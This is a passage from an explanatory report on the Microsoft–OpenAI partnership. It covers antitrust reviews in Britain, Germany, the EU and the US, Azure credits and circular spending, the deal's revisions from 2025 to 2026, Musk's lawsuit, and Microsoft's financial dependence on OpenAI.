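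The CMA has since turned to a 2024 law that lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity, even without a change of control. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, Computer Weekly, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the CMA was conducting a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's software business.

### Germany and the European Union

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already faced a similar problem. Its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023) dates the decision to 23 September 2023, but the authority announced it only two days before Altman's dismissal. German law, like British law, covers influence that falls short of control. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the authority assumes that Microsoft gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. For merger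 control to apply, however, the deal also had to involve a company with substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. By then the authority found no further increase in Microsoft's influence. It said it would look again if that changed.

The EU's test was harder to meet because the EU Merger Regulation applies only if one company gains control over another, meaning decisive influence. The material influence that the British and German authorities found would not have been enough. On 9 January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether it might be able to review Microsoft's investment (*Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, 2024). A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) in April that the Commission would first have to find "a change of control on a lasting basis".

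ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argued in a submission to the Commission that the leadership struggle and the exclusive arrangements together strongly suggested that Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI. It warned the Commission not to let companies avoid scrutiny by calling an investment a "partnership".

On 28 June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission had found that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI. She did not explain the reasoning in her speech, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced in full. The conclusion is plausible because Britain's CMA, which had access to extensive internal documents, later found only material influence, a lower level of control than the EU requires.

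In the same speech, Vestager said that the Commission was sending further questions about the agreement under its antitrust rules to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. These rules cover restrictive agreements between independent companies and abuses of market power, so they can apply whether or not Microsoft controls OpenAI. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and said it was ready to answer more questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

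Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), officials in the Commission's competition department, wrote in the brief *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* that such partnerships can help small developers enter the market by giving them computing power and access to customers, but can also make those developers dependent on large companies, which might then shut out competitors. The brief was not an official Commission position.

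### The American study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025 and said it did not assess whether any conduct was illegal.

The report often attributes a finding to "at least one" partnership, without naming the companies, to protect confidential information, so much of what it describes could concern Amazon or Google instead of Microsoft. The FTC found that at least one cloud company had a right to be consulted by its AI partner. One contract also effectively prevented a developer from releasing a new model on its own before offering it through its partner's cloud.

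According to the report, Microsoft expected to keep receiving information from OpenAI after giving up its observer seat, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. That person was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

The staff also considered how hard it would be for a developer to leave its cloud partner. Exclusivity and long spending commitments are contractual barriers, and software written for one kind of chip or cloud may need rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. By 2023 it was running a far larger business on Azure, so a full move away would probably have been slower and more expensive.

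The report found that at least one cloud company could see sensitive information about its partner's business, including customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one document discussed the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. All three cloud companies were also building their own AI models, so a company with such access could learn which of its partner's products sold best and use that knowledge to compete with them.

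All five commissioners voted to publish the report, according to the FTC, but the two Republicans rejected its section on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff said measuring the effect on competition was beyond its scope. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, and suggested that future work might look at whether such partnerships restrict free speech.

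Ferguson was right that the report does not show harm to competition. To show that, the staff would have needed evidence from rivals and customers. The objection is weaker for switching costs, since an exclusivity clause is meant to make changing supplier harder. In the same statement, Ferguson also wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. Ferguson became chair of the FTC three days after the report came out.

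### The wider investigation and private lawsuits

In late 2024, the FTC opened a separate investigation of Microsoft's wider business, covering cloud computing and software licensing as well as AI. Unlike the study, this investigation can lead directly to a lawsuit.

In October 2025 a group of consumers also filed a proposed class action against Microsoft over its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. They argued that the arrangement had restricted OpenAI's supply of computing power and so kept the price of ChatGPT artificially high. Such a claim is easier to bring than a merger case because it does not depend on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

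The plaintiffs would, however, have to separate the effect of the contract from that of a general shortage of AI chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". According to the FTC, Amazon said in October that almost every company had more demand than capacity, mainly because of a lack of chips. If OpenAI could not have bought much more compute from anyone else at the time, exclusivity would explain less of the price.

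## OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers and the rewriting of the deal, 2023 to 2026

The exclusive Azure contract challenged in the class action tied OpenAI to Microsoft. OpenAI also seems to have received much of the $10 billion in a form it could spend only with Microsoft.

### Azure credits and circular spending

In November 2023 Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion in cash and that much of the rest was cloud computing, according to TechRadar's *Most of Microsoft's $10bn investment in OpenAI has gone on cloud*. Semafor cited unnamed people familiar with the agreement, and neither company had confirmed the split when TechRadar published its article. Microsoft also paid in instalments. Its *Annual report 10-K* (2026) gives total funding commitments of $13.0 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026, leaving more than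 $1 billion outstanding three and a half years after the deal.

Suppose Microsoft invests one dollar in cash in OpenAI. Microsoft records the investment as an asset, not an expense. OpenAI spends the dollar renting Azure's chips to train a model, and Microsoft records the same dollar as cloud revenue. Microsoft now has its dollar back, minus the cost of running the chips, and still has its claim on OpenAI's future profits. If Microsoft provides the dollar as an Azure credit instead, no cash moves. OpenAI receives the right to a dollar's worth of computing and uses it.

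Training a model adds to OpenAI's losses, and Microsoft has to record a share of them in its own accounts. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI produced net losses of $1.5 billion in the financial year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the following year. Microsoft reports these losses under "other income", separately from Azure's sales.

FTC staff called this pattern "circular spending" and thought cloud companies might use it to reduce how much they could lose. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its partner's cloud commitment. But the internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. In another document, a company argued that it would recover its spending on data centres even if its partner failed, because it could use the computers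 itself or rent them to someone else. The FTC did not say which company wrote this, but the reasoning would apply to any large cloud business, including Microsoft's.

The revenue from circular spending was real, since OpenAI used the computers and got models out of them, but it is weaker evidence of demand because the seller supplied the buyer's money. The drawback for OpenAI was that it could not spend Azure credits at Amazon or Google. A competing supplier would have had to offer something better than the computing OpenAI had already been given. The FTC also found that some cloud companies gave their AI partners much larger discounts than those they advertised, though it could not tell how these compared with other private deals.

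### The shortage of 2024

By 2020 Microsoft had built OpenAI's first dedicated supercomputer, which it described that year as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. The two companies agreed on further machines in 2023, but by 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than even those could supply.

One reason was the rising cost of training. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the cost would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. At $10 billion, a single model would cost as much as the whole investment of January 2023. Microsoft was building quickly and had capital spending of $19 billion in the quarter to June 2024, but it also had many other customers to serve and needed chips for Copilot. In October 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft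 was too slow in supplying servers.

The exclusivity terms required OpenAI to get any outside computing capacity through Microsoft. In June 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Oracle announced that they would extend Azure into Oracle's data centres to give OpenAI more capacity. This let OpenAI use Oracle's machines while Microsoft remained its cloud provider.

Microsoft risked being left with empty data centres if it built too much and OpenAI's growth stalled, while OpenAI risked training its models later and having to ration its products if Microsoft built too little. Microsoft decided how much to build, which is a large part of why the CMA thought compute gave it so much influence. By the end of 2024 exclusivity had become awkward for Microsoft as well, because as sole supplier it had to meet all of OpenAI's demand or take the blame for any shortage.

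### Three revisions

The companies rewrote the deal in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026.

| Term | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft only | Microsoft has right of first refusal | Any supplier | Any supplier |
| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |
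| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, to 2030, without AGI | Unchanged | Exclusive until AGI; access to models until 2032, including after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | To 2030 | To 2030 | Until experts verify AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's return as investor | Capped profit share | Capped profit share | About 27% of the equity | About 25% by June |

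### January 2025: the right of first refusal

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for its own use. Its main partners were Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. OpenAI could not carry out this plan with a single cloud supplier, and Microsoft published its new terms with OpenAI the same day.

Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. If OpenAI needed another data centre, it could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined the work. Such a right can deter competitors, who may spend months preparing an offer only to lose the business to the incumbent. But Microsoft could use the right only if it was willing to build, so it could no longer leave OpenAI short of compute by declining to expand.

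Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI building its own computing capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI had needed its permission to do so. In return, OpenAI made a new Azure commitment, which Microsoft called large but did not quantify. Microsoft (2025) stressed that the rest of the contract would continue to 2030, including its rights to OpenAI's technology, revenue sharing in both directions and Azure's exclusivity on the API, through which OpenAI's models were sold to other software companies.

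### October 2025: equity and the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI next revised the deal when OpenAI restructured, which needed Microsoft's consent. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported its conversion into a public benefit corporation and would hold about 27% of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. That implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. Microsoft's share would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

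GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal* compares the stake's $135 billion value with an investment of $13.8 billion, which would be a return of nearly ten times. Microsoft's filings give a lower investment of $13.0 billion, probably because GeekWire's figure includes $750 million that Microsoft reportedly added in October 2024.

The new stake had no cap and was already worth more on paper than the old cap, which would have risen from $92 billion to about $110 billion, before inflation, after one annual increase of 20%. Microsoft lost its priority claim on 75% of early profits, but OpenAI had no profits to distribute. The stake still differs slightly from ordinary shares. Microsoft's percentage is calculated on an "as-converted" basis, as if holders of convertible securities had already exchanged them for common stock. Microsoft also tells investors that its rights in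 a liquidation differ from its percentage of ownership.

Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal in exchange for OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI gave no schedule for the purchases. The trade was good for Microsoft if OpenAI can pay, because the right was worth little when Microsoft could not build capacity fast enough to use it. OpenAI used its new freedom six days later, when it announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

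From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI's board that would trigger the AGI clause. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* treats the board's loss of sole authority as the crucial change. The extension of Microsoft's licence probably mattered more, because it reduced a declaration's effect. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that OpenAI did not describe.

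A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its revenue share. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to "research IP", the contract's term for the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft would otherwise keep that access until 2030. Research IP includes models meant only for internal use, but not the architecture or weights of other models (weights are the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning them. After such a declaration, Microsoft could therefore have kept running and adapting OpenAI's released models, but would have seen less of how OpenAI made the next ones.

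Both companies also gained more freedom to compete. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would face limits on computing power. OpenAI set these limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It could also keep its planned consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence.

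### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Six months later, the companies removed most of the remaining exclusivity. Under terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products, including the API, on any cloud. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products reach Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

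Microsoft's gains were financial. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so a declaration of AGI can no longer end the payments. OpenAI got a cap on the total. OpenAI published neither the percentage nor the cap, but press reports put them at 20% of revenue and $38 billion. If both figures are right, and earlier payments don't count towards the cap, OpenAI will reach it after another $190 billion of revenue.

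The AGI clause now affects little, because exclusivity has ended and the revenue share is fixed. It may still affect Microsoft's access to research methods, since OpenAI did not mention those methods in April.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI helps explain why it agreed. When OpenAI sells a model through Amazon, Azure may lose a sale, but Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. If Microsoft had held only an exclusive licence, it would have had much more reason to resist.

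### Musk's lawsuit

The January 2023 investment was also an important part of Musk's case against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued it in 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. He claimed the $10 billion showed that OpenAI's leaders were taking over a charity for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them.

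The date of the investment mattered as much as its size because it affected how long Musk could be said to have waited before suing. He had sued within two years if the wrong he alleged became apparent only in January 2023, but had waited about five if he should have recognised it in 2019, when OpenAI publicly set up its capped-profit company and took Microsoft's first billion dollars.

Microsoft's defence was that it had made a risky commercial investment in a company it did not run. This is a stronger answer to the charge that Microsoft controlled the charity than to the charge that it helped others exploit the charity, because Microsoft could have helped them without having control.

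On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claim against Microsoft without ruling on its merits. An appeal court would have to overturn the finding on timing before anyone could decide whether Microsoft had done what Musk alleged.

The verdict therefore did not settle whether the nonprofit got a fair deal. In the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit exchanged its claim on all profits above the investors' caps for about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft received. If OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped, that 26% could be worth less than the claim the nonprofit gave up.

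### Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI

In the financial year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments, according to the *Annual report 10-K*. That was more than it had ever invested in OpenAI. Microsoft discloses the figure because its stake makes OpenAI a "related party" under American accounting rules.

The business had also outgrown circular spending, in which OpenAI paid Microsoft with Microsoft's own money. Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion since 2019. Even if OpenAI had spent all of that with Microsoft in this one year, it would have covered less than half of the $24.1 billion. OpenAI must have paid most of the total from its own sales and other investors' money.

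In the following quarter, which ended in September 2026, Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI, about 11% of Microsoft's total. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) takes the figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing and notes that it was more than Microsoft made from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices. In January 2023 a spokesperson had called the investment financially immaterial.

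OpenAI matters even more to the parts of Microsoft that are growing fastest. Azure's revenue that quarter rose 48% to $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). OpenAI's $10 billion would be 30% of that if all of it counted as Azure revenue, but some of it is revenue share, which Microsoft may record elsewhere.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an estimate based on Microsoft's filings. A rough check gives a similar share, since $24.1 billion is 65% of the $37 billion annual rate that Microsoft (2026) reported for its AI business in the quarter to March. The two figures cover different periods, and Microsoft may not count all of OpenAI's payments as AI revenue, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.

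Microsoft had not yet collected all of this revenue in cash. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion, equal to a quarter of the year's total. OpenAI's bills were rising quickly and the October 2025 agreement had spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period, so the debt does not necessarily mean that OpenAI was struggling to pay.

Microsoft's stake has also become very valuable. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives the company's valuation as $852 billion. At that price Microsoft's 25% would be worth about $213 billion. Microsoft records the stake at $12 billion at most in its accounts, because the accounting follows OpenAI's book value rather than what investors would pay for the shares.

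Microsoft's larger risk comes from what it has agreed to build and rent. At the end of June 2026, its customers had signed commercial contracts for $678 billion of future revenue. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, before subtracting any purchases already made under it, would equal 37% of that. Microsoft had also signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres and some lasting 20 years. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft could offer the space to other customers, as the cloud company in the FTC's documents planned to do. But whatever stopped OpenAI from paying might well also reduce other companies' demand for AI computing.
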